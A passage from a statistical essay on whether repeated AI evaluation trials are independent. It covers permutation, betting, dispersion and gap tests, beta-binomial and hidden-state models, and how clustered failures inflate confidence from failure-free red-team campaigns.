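Reporting only the best of several statistics is not allowed, because each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. Ten independent tests at the 5% level produce at least one false alarm about 40% of the time. Ritzwoller and Romano faced this problem when they tested the 26 shooters from the 1985 experiment. After they corrected for the number of tests, only one shooter still showed clear evidence of streaks. He hit 16 shots in a row right after missing 15 out of 18.

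An evaluator who repeats many tasks has many short sequences, like those of the 26 shooters. Shuffling the outcomes of all tasks together would make differences in difficulty look like dependence. Ritzwoller and Romano's joint test preserves each task's failure rate by shuffling each sequence separately, then averages the statistic over all of them. In Anthropic's browser test, at most the 10 scenarios with a successful attack could contribute, because shuffling identical outcomes changes nothing.

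A permutation test checks whether the trials are exchangeable. It can reject because neighbouring outcomes are correlated, because the failure rate drifted, or because of some subtler pattern. All of these matter to an evaluator who wants to use the i.i.d. formula, but someone who only wants to know whether neighbours are correlated needs a modified test. According to *Permutation Testing for Dependence in Time Series* (2020), simple shuffling can give the wrong false alarm rate for this narrower question, even in large samples. The remedy is to divide the autocorrelation by an estimate of its standard error before comparing it with the shuffled values.

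### Betting against independence

The tests so far assume the number of trials is fixed in advance, but evaluators often watch the results come in and stop when they think they have seen enough. Someone who recomputes a p-value after every trial and stops as soon as it falls below 0.05 will raise a false alarm far more than 5% of the time.

Tests by betting avoid this problem. An imaginary bettor starts with $1 and bets on the outcomes at odds that would be fair if the trials were i.i.d. The bettor's wealth measures the evidence against independence, and the tester rejects at the 5% level if it ever reaches $20.

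A test that bets on one outcome at a time has no power to detect dependence. Suppose a bet multiplies the bettor's wealth by u if the next trial fails and by v if it passes. Independence allows any failure rate p, so the bet is fair only if the average multiplier, pu + (1 − p)v, is at most 1 for every p. A failure rate close to 100% forces u to be at most 1, and a rate close to zero does the same for v, so the bettor can never win. Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues (2021) prove the general result in *Testing exchangeability*.

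Saha and Ramdas (2023), in *Testing exchangeability by pairwise betting*, avoid this problem by taking the trials two at a time. After each pair, the bettor learns the two outcomes but not their order and, if they differ, bets on which came first. Under independence, both orders have probability p(1 − p), so they are equally likely whatever the unknown failure rate p is.

To place the bet, the bettor uses the earlier trials to estimate how often a failure follows a pass and how often a failure follows another failure. These estimates give one of the two orders a probability q and the other 1 − q. The bet then multiplies the bettor's wealth by 2q if the first order is the true one and by 2(1 − q) if the second is. If the trials are independent, each order happens half the time, so the average multiplier is (2q + 2(1 − q))/2 = 1 and the expected wealth stays at $1 for any q.

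In the log, the first unequal pair is trials 9 and 10. Before that pair, the bettor has seen six passes and two failures. No pass has yet followed a failure, so the bettor adds one to each transition count to avoid an estimate of zero. This gives a 2/3 chance that a failure follows a failure and a 1/4 chance that a failure follows a pass. Because trial 8 was a failure, the order "failure, pass" has a probability of 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9, and the order "pass, failure" has a probability of 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. One of the two must have happened, so q is 8/11 for "failure, pass". The trials did occur in that order, so the bettor's wealth rises to $1.45.

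The log has only three more unequal pairs. The bettor wins those bets too, with multipliers of 1.43, 1.54 and 1.38, and finishes with $4.43, well short of $20. No bettor could have reached $20 on this log, because a bet can at most double the wealth and four doublings give $16.

The tester may check the wealth after every pair because the limit on false alarms covers all the checks together. If the bettor quits on reaching $20, the expected wealth on quitting is at most $1, because no quitting rule can make a fair game profitable. If the chance of ever reaching $20 were greater than 1 in 20, the expected wealth would exceed $1. Under independence, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, even if the campaign never ends. The tester may stop only after an even number of trials, because in the middle of a pair the bettor would already know the order.

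Saha and Ramdas prove that the test eventually rejects with probability one if the outcomes form a first-order Markov chain in which a failure is more likely, or less likely, after a failure than after a pass, and neither outcome ever makes the next one certain. Under these conditions, the bettor's wealth grows exponentially. They extend the result to other sequences in which the frequencies of short patterns approach fixed values, subject to two conditions on patterns of three outcomes. The method also works for graded scores, and they prove a similar result for the case where each score depends partly on the previous one.

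Ramdas and colleagues had already solved this another way, by playing many games at once, one for each possible failure rate, and counting only the lowest wealth among them. If the trials are i.i.d., the game that uses the true failure rate is fair, and the lowest wealth can't exceed the wealth in that game. The tester may therefore stop after any trial, odd or even. The bettor spreads the initial dollar over all first-order Markov chains, using weights chosen in advance.

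On the log, the lowest wealth after 40 trials is about $4.0. In Christoffersen's test, the two-rate model was 165 times as likely as the single-rate model, but only with the best-fitting rates chosen in hindsight. The bettor has to commit beforehand, which for this kind of bet reduces the wealth by a factor that grows roughly in proportion to the number of trials and is about 40 here.

The two methods end up with similar sums on this log, but if it continued with the same transition frequencies, the parallel games would typically reach $20 after about 55 trials in total, and pairwise betting after about 140. Pairwise betting is slower because it can't use pairs with equal outcomes. The parallel games also did better in Saha and Ramdas's simulations of four Markov chains, but they work only for outcomes with a few possible values, such as pass and fail.

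Betting also lets the tester avoid choosing how far back to look. Ramdas and colleagues suggest dividing the initial dollar among bettors who consider the last outcome, the last two, the last three and so on. The bettor who looks k outcomes back receives a share of 6/(π²k²), so the first gets 61 cents, the second 15 and the third 7, and all the shares add up to $1. If any bettor can make a lot of money on the sequence, the total grows at nearly the same rate. The tester loses only a constant factor, equal to one dollar divided by that bettor's initial share.

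## Goodness-of-fit tests on failure counts and on gaps between failures

Order tests examine the log trial by trial. A goodness-of-fit test instead tallies the number of failures in each batch of trials, or the gaps between consecutive failures, and measures how far the frequency of each value differs from what would be expected if the trials were i.i.d. Either tally is much shorter than the log, and the test does not detect dependence that leaves the tally unchanged.

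### Failures per batch

Cut the 40-trial log into four batches of ten, and they contain 3, 4, 2 and 3 failures. If the trials are i.i.d. with failure rate p, the number of failures in a batch of m trials follows the binomial distribution, which has mean mp and variance mp(1 − p). At the log's rate of 30%, that is a mean of 3 and a variance of 2.1. The dispersion statistic adds up the squared distances from the mean and divides by this variance:

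X² = (0 + 1 + 1 + 0)/2.1 = 0.95.

Under independence, the statistic roughly follows a chi-square distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of batches because the tester estimated the rate from the same counts. The observed value of 0.95 gives p = 0.81, so this test does not reject independence, although the runs test rejected it for the same log with p = 0.0009.

The log passes because each batch contains one burst of failures, along with the passes around it. The test uses only the number of failures in each batch, so it can't detect that they came in a row. About 136 million different logs have the counts 3, 4, 2 and 3, and they all score 0.95. The test also ignores the order of the batches, so a log in which failures became more frequent, with counts of 2, 3, 3 and 4, would get the same score.

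The design effect quantifies this explanation. Neighbouring outcomes in the log are positively correlated, but outcomes three to six places apart are negatively correlated. Including all nine distances in the formula gives a design effect of about 0.6 for a batch of ten, so batch counts should vary less than counts from independent trials.

The error bar depends on how much the totals vary, not on how the failures are arranged, which is some reason to trust the count test over the order tests. But four counts give a very poor estimate of a variance. A rough 95% interval for the ratio of the true variance to the binomial variance runs from 0.1 to 4.4, and at the upper end the correct standard error would be about twice the i.i.d. figure.

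The result also depends on how the tester divides the log into batches. In batches of five, the failure counts are 0, 3, 1, 3, 0, 2, 3 and 0, and p drops to 0.06. In batches of four, p is back up to 0.43. The tester should fix the batch length beforehand, preferably to match a natural unit of the setup, such as a server session or a day.

### Overdispersion

Counts that vary more than the binomial distribution allows are *overdispersed*. The standard explanation is that every batch has its own failure rate, drawn from a distribution with mean p and standard deviation σ. The variance of a count is then the average variance within a batch plus the variance of the batch means:

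variance = mp(1 − p) + m(m − 1)σ².

Dividing by the binomial variance mp(1 − p) gives the design effect for a coin drawn from a bag, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ = σ²/(p(1 − p)). With the earlier bag of 20% and 80% coins, drawing a new coin for every ten tosses gives counts of tails with 4.24 times the binomial variance.

Failure counts can therefore reveal a common cause that order tests miss because it stays constant throughout a campaign. If the cause changes between campaigns, it will add to the spread of their failure totals. The tester needs several campaigns to detect this, because all batches from a single campaign share the same value of the cause.

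Overdispersion does not identify the kind of dependence. *Overdispersed and Markovian Children* (Hjort, 2026) analyses nineteenth-century records of the first eight children in 38,495 families in Saxony. If each child had independently had a 48.4% chance of being a girl, about 192 families should have had eight boys and 117 eight girls. The actual numbers were 264 and 161. The variance in the number of girls per family was 1.081 times the binomial variance. In 10,000 simulations of the binomial model, this ratio exceeded 1.016 only 1% of the time.

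Hjort fitted two models. In the first, a beta-binomial model, couples differ in their probability of having a girl, with a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points. This is common-cause dependence, with each family's probability drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. In the second, all couples are alike, but each child's sex has a correlation of 0.044 with the previous child's, which is serial dependence. The mismatch with the observed frequencies is 13.6 for the beta-binomial model and 13.2 for the serial model, compared with 159.4 for the binomial model.

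Data on some 308,000 children could not separate the two models, because the records give the number of girls in each family but not the order of births. The fits are so close because the design effects are nearly equal. A correlation of 0.0116 between every pair of siblings gives 1 + 7 × 0.0116 = 1.081, and a correlation of 0.044 between consecutive siblings that fades with distance in birth order gives 1.080. Readers of an evaluation that reports only "3 failures out of 10" for each batch have the same problem, because they cannot see the order of the results.

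Tarone (1979), in *Testing the Goodness of Fit of the Binomial Distribution*, derived tests that are optimal in large samples against the beta-binomial and related alternatives, and showed that they are close relatives of the dispersion test above. For N batches of equal size m, the formula in R Documentation's *calpha.test* amounts to

z = (mX² − Nm)/√(2Nm(m − 1)).

The tester rejects at the 5% level if z exceeds 1.64. For the log, z is (9.5 − 40)/26.8, or −1.1. With equal batches, z is a rescaled X², so Tarone's test is insensitive to the same features of the log as X². It is also one-sided, so counts that are too even never lead to rejection.

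### When the batches are tasks

When a benchmark is repeated, the trials of each task form a batch. A dispersion test on the failure counts of these batches nearly always rejects, simply because some tasks are harder than others. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) had 16 models attempt 99 recent programming problems five times under each of two prompts. With the more detailed prompt, all five trials had the same outcome on about 80% of the problems. The median correlation between two trials of the same problem was 0.74, so the counts had about four times the binomial variance.

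To take difficulty out of the comparison, a tester can use Cochran's Q, a test from 1950. Put the outcomes in a table with one row per task and one column for each round of trials. Let k be the number of rounds, Rᵢ the failures in row i, Cⱼ the failures in column j, and C̄ the average of the Cⱼ. Then

Q = k(k − 1) Σ(Cⱼ − C̄)² / ΣRᵢ(k − Rᵢ).

If every order of the outcomes within a row is equally probable, and the tasks don't affect each other, Q roughly follows a chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. The calculation takes the row totals as given, so a hard task can't inflate Q. Tasks that always pass or always fail don't affect Q, because they add nothing to the denominator and the same amount to every column total.

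Suppose ten tasks each fail in two of four rounds, and a server overload during the third round makes all ten fail. The other ten failures are split 3, 3 and 4 among the remaining rounds. Then Q = 12 × 34/40 = 10.2, and p is 0.017. Q is good at detecting this kind of dependence, where a disturbance affects many tasks in the same round.

It is much worse at detecting dependence between trials of the same task. If a cache makes round 2 repeat round 1 and round 4 repeat round 3, every mixed row (one with both passes and failures) is 1100 or 0011. When these two patterns are equally likely, Q still averages 3, as it would under independence, and with many tasks the test rejects only about 11% of the time. If the cache returns the same answer in all four rounds, there are no mixed rows and Q can't be computed.

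Zhou and colleagues applied the test to 14 of their models, leaving out two with irregular settings. Summed over the models, Q was 42.7 with the detailed prompt and 53.8 with a shorter one, on 56 degrees of freedom (p = 0.90 and 0.56). Adjacent trials of a problem with mixed outcomes agreed slightly less often than non-adjacent ones (49.7% against 51.9%, p = 0.09), so there was no sign of positive dependence.

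This evidence is weaker than it looks because the five trials of a problem were separate requests in one batch job, which the provider could process in any order. Trial 3 of one problem may have been processed hours away from trial 3 of another, so an overload in the middle of the job need not have affected one column more than the others. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their checks could not detect drift over the hours of the job or a cached response served every time. They recommend that anyone testing independence timestamp the requests or deliberately interleave them.

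### Overdispersion in AI benchmarks

Researchers can also use a statistical model to account for task difficulty, then check for overdispersion in what remains. Buran and Čadek did this in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, using AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, and Toolathlon, a benchmark of practical tasks in which agents use software tools. They start with the Rasch model from educational testing, in which the log-odds of success equal the agent's ability minus the task's difficulty. In the plain version, repeated trials of one agent on one task are independent and have that same probability of success. The extended version replaces the binomial distribution with a beta-binomial, whose one extra parameter, κ, controls how much the probability for a particular agent and task can differ from the Rasch value. Two trials of the same agent on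 the same task then have a correlation of 1/(κ + 1).

The extension fitted both benchmarks much better. It hardly changed the agents' ranking (the correlation was at least 0.995), but Buran and Čadek conclude that standard methods substantially underestimate uncertainty, which matters when comparing two agents with similar results.

Such a statistical model has to explain why most of Toolathlon's published results are unanimous. According to *Capable but Unreliable* (2026), the results cover 22 models and 108 tasks with three trials each, and only 515 of the 2,286 model-task pairs with all three trials had mixed outcomes. Unanimous results are not surprising when a strong model attempts an easy task, but overdispersion means they are also more common than expected when ability and difficulty are about equal.

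The better fit shows that ability and difficulty don't fully determine the success rate. It isn't evidence that trials influence each other, because the beta-binomial also assumes that they don't. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026), which uses the beta-binomial for repeated evaluations, describes the attempts at a task as conditionally independent given the task's own success rate. One possible reason for the better fit is that the trials of a pair shared some temporary condition, such as an overloaded server. Another is that some models are unusually good or bad at particular tasks, and counts cannot distinguish between these explanations.

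A related benchmark lends some support to the second. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026, a team that includes Buran and Čadek) gave ten models four attempts each at finding 95 known security flaws in real software, both with and without a generated briefing on the code. The beta-binomial version of the Rasch model again scored clearly higher on a measure of predictive accuracy, by 155 points (standard error 21). Simecek and colleagues take this as confirmation that repeated attempts are more correlated than binomial sampling allows, which is true relative to the Rasch probabilities. But they also report that different models miss different flaws. One attempt from each of the four leading models finds 68 flaws on average, against 65 for four attempts by the best model. If models have their own blind spots, one model's attempts at the same flaw will agree more often than the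 Rasch probabilities imply, even when each attempt starts afresh.

(The paper states at one point that a smaller κ means less agreement between attempts than independent coin flips would give. In the model as written it means more, because the probabilities move towards 0 and 1.)

The distinction affects the error bar. With the tasks held fixed, blind spots do not make the trials dependent, but an overloaded server does, because another campaign next week would give different results.

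### Gaps between failures

Instead of counting failures, the tester can measure the gap from each failure to the next, in trials. For a gap of g, the next g − 1 trials must pass and the one after them must fail. If the trials are i.i.d., the probabilities multiply:

P(gap = g) = (1 − p)^(g − 1) × p.

If trials are independent and each fails with probability p, the gaps between failures follow a geometric distribution with mean 1/p. The most probable gap is always 1, meaning two failures in a row. Successive gaps are independent because each depends on a different set of trials.

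The log's 12 failures leave 11 gaps: 1, 1, 6, 1, 1, 1, 8, 1, 5, 1 and 1.

| Gap | Observed | Expected at a failure rate of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 4 or more | 3 | 3.8 |

The chi-square statistic is 10.8 on 3 degrees of freedom, which gives p ≈ 0.01. This p-value is unreliable because every expected count is below 5, the usual minimum for the chi-square approximation. It also depends on an estimated failure rate, and the choice of estimate is debatable. The gaps cover only the 27 trials after the first failure through the last one. Of those trials, 11 (41%) failed, and using that rate lowers the statistic to 7.2. Shuffling the log avoids both problems, and only about 7 in 10,000 shuffles have eight or more gaps of 1.

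The test on batch counts did not reject independence for this log, but the gap test does, because it uses the order of the results and a gap of 1 means two failures in a row. It mostly repeats the runs test, which counts streaks. With 12 failures, eight gaps of 1 mean that the failures form four streaks.

Here the tester discards the order of the gaps. Suppose a log opens with a failure and continues with 64 gaps in exact geometric proportion for a failure rate of one half: 32 gaps of 1, 16 of 2, 8 of 3, 4 of 4, 2 of 5, one of 6 and one of 7. Expected and observed frequencies agree in every category (the last being "7 or more"), so the chi-square statistic is zero, the best possible fit. If the same gaps are sorted from short to long, the log begins with 33 failures in a row, then alternates between passes and failures for 32 trials, and ends with failures that become steadily rarer. Of the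 first 64 trials 48 fail, and of the last 64 only 17. These trials clearly don't look i.i.d., and the log might come from an attacker whom the defences gradually shut out. But the gap frequencies are unchanged, so the statistic is still zero.

The runs test also misses the dependence in the sorted log. Sorting the gaps doesn't change how many of them are longer than 1, so the log still has 65 streaks, and 65.0 are expected under independence. A test on batch counts detects the dependence. Eight batches of 16 trials contain 16, 16, 8, 8, 6, 4, 4 and 3 failures, which gives X² = 47 on 7 degrees of freedom and a p-value below one in a million. This log therefore fails the count test but passes the gap test, the reverse of the 40-trial log.

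A tester can fix the gap test by also checking whether short gaps tend to follow short gaps. But that check uses the order of the gaps, so it belongs with the order tests.

### Steps to success inside a trial

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), a paper on the reliability of AI agents, also uses a goodness-of-fit test. The test checks a model of the steps within trials, though it is easy to mistake for a test of independence between trials. The paper's program, TraceToChain, fits a Markov chain to records of an agent's steps. In the chain, the agent moves between states such as planning, calling a tool and retrying until it succeeds or fails. The program then uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare how many steps successful trials took with how many the chain predicts. The test statistic is the largest difference, over all numbers of steps, between the predicted and observed shares of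 successful trials that have finished by that step. TraceToChain accepts the chain if p exceeds 0.05 and a second check finds that the next step depends only on the current state and not also on the one before.

The program accepted the chains for all seven agent frameworks in the main experiment. The largest difference was 4.7 percentage points and the lowest p-value was 0.776. However, the records were synthetic. For each framework, a known Markov chain generated 400 trials, half for fitting and half for testing. The experiment therefore shows that the program can recover a chain when there is one, but not that real agents behave like one. The p-values are also suspiciously high. If the test were exactly calibrated, seven independent p-values would all be at least 0.776 only about once in 35,000 experiments. A likely reason is that step counts are whole numbers, while the standard Kolmogorov–Smirnov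 p-value assumes a continuous quantity and is too high when many values are tied.

Steps to success resemble gaps between failures, and in the simplest case they follow the same distribution. If an agent has only one working state, and every step leads to success with probability μ and to failure with probability ε, the number of steps in successful trials is geometric with rate μ + ε. But the steps are counted within a trial, so each successful trial contributes a single number, and the order of the trials does not affect the comparison. Listing all the successful trials before the failed ones would not change the result. Entering every trial twice would not change the largest difference either, although half the entries would be copies. The method assumes that trials are independent, and *Measuring the Unmeasurable* states this assumption and lists it among the threats to the method's validity.

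Even within a trial, a test on the distribution of waiting times can miss dependence. When the synthetic agents' next step depended on their last two states, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejected none of the 15 sets of records, while the second check rejected all of them.

The same paper does propose a count-based diagnostic for dependence between trials. If k trials are i.i.d. with success rate R, all of them succeed with probability R^k. If they share a hidden condition that varies from one group of k trials to the next, they all succeed more often than that. For five tosses of one coin from the bag, with tails as success, R is 50% and R⁵ is 3.1%, but all five tosses land tails 16.4% of the time. An evaluator can compare R^k with the observed rate of unanimous success without knowing the order of the trials. The paper counts task difficulty as a possible hidden condition, so when each group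 contains the trials of one task, an excess of unanimous successes may mean only that some tasks are easy.

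## The view that the estimate should allow for dependence

On the third view, the error bar should allow for dependence even if the evaluator resets the system before every trial and none of the tests above, applied to the log, rejects independence. Neither the resets nor the tests establish independence, so it is still an assumption, and the estimate should account for the evaluator's doubt about it.

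Salako and Zhao criticise earlier models of dependent failures for leaving "no room for uncertainty" about whether trials are dependent. Fitting such a model gives a single best estimate, which treats the trials as either dependent or independent. Salako and Zhao prefer an idea that the statistician David Draper proposed in 1995. An analyst who doubts an assumption moves to a larger model that contains it as a special case, and spreads belief over the whole of that model.

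An evaluator who has a fair idea of what form the dependence takes can model it and correct the error bar. Otherwise, the evaluator can work out how much dependence could distort the result and claim only what would still hold in the worst case.

### A campaign with two possible failure rates

Suppose a provider's servers are either quiet or overloaded throughout a campaign, with equal probability. An agent fails 10% of its trials on quiet servers and 50% on overloaded ones. The evaluator doesn't know which condition holds, but the trials are independent given the condition.

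The average failure rate is 30%. Two trials in the same campaign both fail with probability

(0.1² + 0.5²)/2 = 0.13,

compared with 0.3² = 0.09 for independent trials. The difference of 0.04 is the covariance. Dividing it by the variance of a single outcome (0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21) gives a correlation of 0.19. With 200 trials the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.19, or about 39, so the campaign says about as much about the average failure rate as five independent trials.

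Suppose the servers happen to be quiet and 20 of the 200 trials fail. The usual formula gives 10% plus or minus 4 points, which is a good estimate for quiet servers but far from the average of 30%. If the evaluator multiplies the variance by 39, the margin grows to 26 points and the interval includes the average. No test on this log would have shown that the correction was needed, because the server condition never changed.

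Extending the campaign hardly helps. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, derive how much the nth trial adds to the effective sample size:

(1 − ρ)/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)².

At a correlation of 0.19, the 200th trial in a campaign adds about as much information as 0.0005 of an independent trial. Spreading the trials across campaigns is far better. If the 200 trials are split into twenty campaigns of ten, each with its own draw of server conditions, the design effect is 2.7 and the trials are equivalent to about 74 independent ones.

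Several campaigns also allow the evaluator to estimate the correlation. Bay and Yearick recommend a standard estimator from survey statistics. For campaigns of n trials each, it is

ρ̂ = (B − W)/(B + (n − 1)W),

where B is n times the variance of the campaigns' failure rates, and W is the average variance of the outcomes within a campaign. Suppose four campaigns of 200 trials have 20, 104, 97 and 23 failures. Then B is 10.45, W is 0.174 and the estimated correlation is 0.23, close to the true 0.19. But four campaigns are few. One time in eight, all four meet the same server condition, and the estimate comes out near zero.

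If the campaigns cover many tasks, the evaluator also has to separate dependence from difficulty. Bay and Yearick write the correlation between two trials of the same task as

ρ = ρ_b + (1 − ρ_b)ρ_w,

where ρ_b comes from differences in difficulty between tasks and ρ_w from dependence between repeated trials of one task. A benchmark with a difficulty term of 0.4 and the server problem above would have a pooled correlation of 0.51. For a claim about exactly these tasks, only the part due to the servers should widen the error bar.

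### Several attempts at the same task

Agent evaluations often report the results of k attempts together. The measure pass@k is the probability that at least one attempt passes, and pass^k is the probability that all of them do. If attempts are independent and each passes with probability R, pass@k is 1 − (1 − R)^k and pass^k is R^k.

With the two server conditions R is 0.7, so for three attempts the formulas give 0.973 and 0.343. The true values are

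pass@3 = 1 − (0.1³ + 0.5³)/2 = 0.937

pass^3 = (0.9³ + 0.5³)/2 = 0.427.

Dependence makes the agent look more consistent. It also makes retrying less useful, because overloaded servers stay overloaded for the second and third attempts.

The direction of both errors is general. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* proves that if the attempts share a hidden condition and are otherwise independent, then

pass^k ≥ R^k and pass@k ≤ 1 − (1 − R)^k.

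For two attempts, the average of the squared pass rate is the square of the average rate plus the variance, so pass^2 is too high by the variance of the hidden rate, here 0.04, and pass@2 is too low by the same amount. For larger k, the proof uses Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. The formulas are right for two or more attempts only if the hidden rate never varies. Bay and Yearick prove the same inequality for pass@k and add that the shortfall can only grow as the hidden rates spread further around the same average.

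These inequalities apply to dependence that arises from common causes, but not to every kind of serial dependence. If passes and failures tend to alternate, two consecutive passes are less likely than they would be under independence, and both errors change sign.

In red-teaming, the attacker needs only one attack to succeed. Ten attacks with a 30% success rate would all fail 2.8% of the time if they were independent, but under the two server conditions they all fail 17.5% of the time. The independence formula therefore overstates how much an attacker gains by repeating attacks within one campaign. It also understates how often a vulnerable system withstands all ten attacks, which is the more dangerous mistake for someone who wants to certify the system.

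### More than two rates

Server load can have more than two levels. The beta-binomial model described above allows any failure rate between 0 and 1, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters α and β. The average failure rate is α/(α + β), and any two trials in the same campaign have a correlation of 1/(α + β + 1).

To match the average of 30% and the correlation of 0.19, α must be 1.275 and β 2.975. The probability that k trials all pass is then a product of k fractions,

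β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × (β + 2)/(α + β + 2) × …

For three trials this is 0.422, compared with 0.427 with two rates, and pass@3 is 0.932 instead of 0.937. The design effect is identical. An evaluator who needs only the error bar or results for a few attempts can use either model.

The choice matters much more for long stretches without a failure. Fifty trials all pass 0.26% of the time with two rates and 2.7% of the time with the beta distribution, because the latter sometimes produces failure rates close to zero. With independent trials, this would happen about once in 56 million campaigns. Bay and Yearick show that under a beta distribution, the probability of never seeing a given outcome shrinks only as a power of the number of trials, whereas with a fixed rate it shrinks exponentially. So even a perfectly measured correlation doesn't determine the probability of a campaign with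 no failures, which depends on how often the hidden failure rate is very low. That frequency is hard to estimate from ordinary data.

### A hidden condition that changes during a session

So far the hidden condition has lasted for the whole campaign, but in a *hidden Markov model* it can change. After each trial the system stays in its current hidden state or moves to another, with fixed probabilities, and each state has its own failure rate. The two-rate campaign is the special case in which the state never changes. If the servers instead had a 5% chance of switching between quiet and overloaded after each trial, the correlation between two outcomes would shrink as the number of trials between them grew, and the design effect for 200 trials would fall from 39 to about 4.

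A model that allows for dependence suits conversations in which earlier answers stay in the context. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) built a reliability model for i.i.d. tasks in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*. They restricted it to fresh sessions because agents and long conversations carry information from task to task. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) extended that model with hidden states in *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs*. They also considered predicting each outcome directly from earlier ones, or using a model with sudden breaks in performance, but chose hidden states because they expected unobserved conditions to persist and shift gradually.

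They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 each answer reading-comprehension questions in one continuous conversation and solve programming tasks in another. To choose the number of hidden states, they fitted the hidden-state model to the first 70% of each session and checked how much probability it assigned to the remaining outcomes. With a single state, the order of the outcomes carries no information.

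One state predicted best for Claude's programming session and GPT-5.2's reading comprehension session. Three states predicted best for the other two sessions, but the improvement over one state was tiny. The held-out outcomes were 1.24 times as probable under three states as under one in Claude's reading session, and 1.31 times as probable in GPT-5.2's programming session. A betting test would need a factor of 20 to reject independence at the 5% level.

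The three states found in Claude's reading session had success rates of 95%, 66% and 16%, and each had at least a 93% chance of continuing to the next question. If real, this would be serious dependence. But the published rates and transition probabilities imply a long-run success rate of about 69%, while the model's estimate for the next question averages 89%. The published values may be averages over many plausible fits that don't belong together. Either way, they are poor evidence that Claude passed through three distinct conditions.

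Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues put more weight on the width of the resulting intervals. For Claude's reading comprehension, the hidden-state model gave a 95% interval about 22 percentage points wide, much wider than the independent model's, and they conclude that assuming independence understates the uncertainty. Their own checks, however, indicate that much of the extra width comes from estimating extra parameters. When they shuffled the outcomes completely, which destroys any dependence on order, the interval grew slightly, to 23 points. On artificial data with independent outcomes, the hidden-state interval was 15 points wide, while the independent model's was under 3. The hidden-state estimate was also further from the truth (2.2 points off, against 0.8).

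The hidden-state model does work when outcomes are dependent. On artificial data whose hidden state had a 90% chance of persisting, its reliability estimate was off by 0.06 points, compared with 0.75 for the independent model, and it gave the held-out outcomes about a billion times the probability. An evaluator can therefore test for dependence by comparing how well the two models predict new outcomes. If the hidden-state model predicts them far better, the outcomes are probably dependent, but a wider interval alone may not reflect dependence.

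### Campaigns without a failure

The test campaigns that matter most for safety often record no failures, so evaluators cannot estimate from the results how correlated failures are. They can still ask how probable those results would be if the system were unsafe and its failures came in bursts.

Klotz's model, introduced above with the runs test, gives a simple answer. Let x be the failure rate and λ the probability that a failure follows a failure. The trials are independent if λ equals x, and failures cluster if λ is larger. For the failure rate to stay at x throughout, failures after a failure and failures after a pass must together make up x:

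x = xλ + (1 − x)q,

where q is the probability that a failure follows a pass. Solving this gives q = x(1 − λ)/(1 − x). In a clean campaign the first trial passes, and then each of the other n − 1 trials passes after a pass, so

P(no failure in n trials) = (1 − x)(1 − q)^(n − 1).

A system that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance (0.99^300) of passing 300 independent trials in a row. If each failure instead has a 90% chance of being followed by another, and the overall failure rate is still 1%, then q, the probability of a failure after a pass, is only 0.00101, and the chance of passing all 300 trials is 73%. Failures then come in bursts that last ten trials on average, so a new burst begins only about once in 1,000 trials, and most sets of 300 trials fall between two bursts.

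Published sample-size rules rely on the 5% figure. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how many clean trials are needed so that a system with an unacceptable failure rate would pass them all less than 5% of the time. A failure rate of 1% requires 299 trials and a rate of 0.1% requires 2,995, and Kaur states that the trials must be approximately independent. With the bursts above, the 1% system would need 2,956 trials, about ten times as many. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 attack prompts, more than meets the requirement for independent trials at 1%. A system with that failure rate would pass all 520 prompts only 0.5% of the time if the trials were independent, but 59% of the time with the bursts.

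Kaur discusses a different source of clustering, prompts written from the same template, and notes that any positive correlation makes a result with no failures more probable. Kaur calls putting the effective sample size into the binomial formula only a rough guide, because the design effect describes variances. A beta-binomial calculation is more accurate. Suppose 300 prompts come from 30 templates, with a correlation of 0.1 between results for prompts from the same template. The effective sample size is 158, which suggests that a system with a 1% failure rate has a 20% chance of passing all 300 prompts. The beta-binomial calculation gives 12%.

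The result is much worse if all 300 trials share one hidden condition. With the same failure rate and the same correlation of 0.1, the beta-binomial probability of a campaign with no failures is 72%, nearly the same as with Klotz's bursts. Running 3,000 trials lowers the probability to 5% for the bursts but only to 59% for the shared condition, because a campaign that starts with a very low failure rate keeps that rate throughout.

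However dependent the trials are, the probability of a clean campaign can't exceed 1 − x, because the first trial has to pass. Klotz's model reaches this limit when λ is 1 and every outcome copies the one before. Salako and Zhao point out that a system that fails more than once in 10,000 demands could then pass any number of tests with a probability of up to 99.99%, so the limit is not reassuring.

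### Conservative Bayesian inference

An evaluator who thinks such extreme dependence is improbable, but can't rule it out, needs a way to give it some weight. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, use Bayesian inference. This starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible state of affairs before the data are seen, and then raises or lowers each probability according to how well that state of affairs predicts the data. A full prior would have to cover every combination of failure rate and dependence, and most people can't honestly specify that much. In Salako and Zhao's method, the evaluator specifies only a few numbers and assumes the worst about the rest.

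The assessor states the highest acceptable failure rate, say 1%, the stricter target that the developers aimed for, say 0.1%, and a confidence that they met that target, say 75%. These numbers come from one of Salako and Zhao's examples, except that both rates are a hundred times larger here. The assessor also states a confidence that failures cluster, say 5%, and a confidence that they alternate with passes, say zero. The remaining 95% is confidence in independence. Their earlier paper still required a complete prior for the failure rate.

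Infinitely many priors agree with these statements. The method searches them for the one that gives the least confidence, after the data are seen, that the system meets the 1% limit. A campaign without failures is evidence for whichever hypothesis makes that result more probable, so the worst prior makes it as improbable as possible for an acceptable system and as probable as possible for an unacceptable one.

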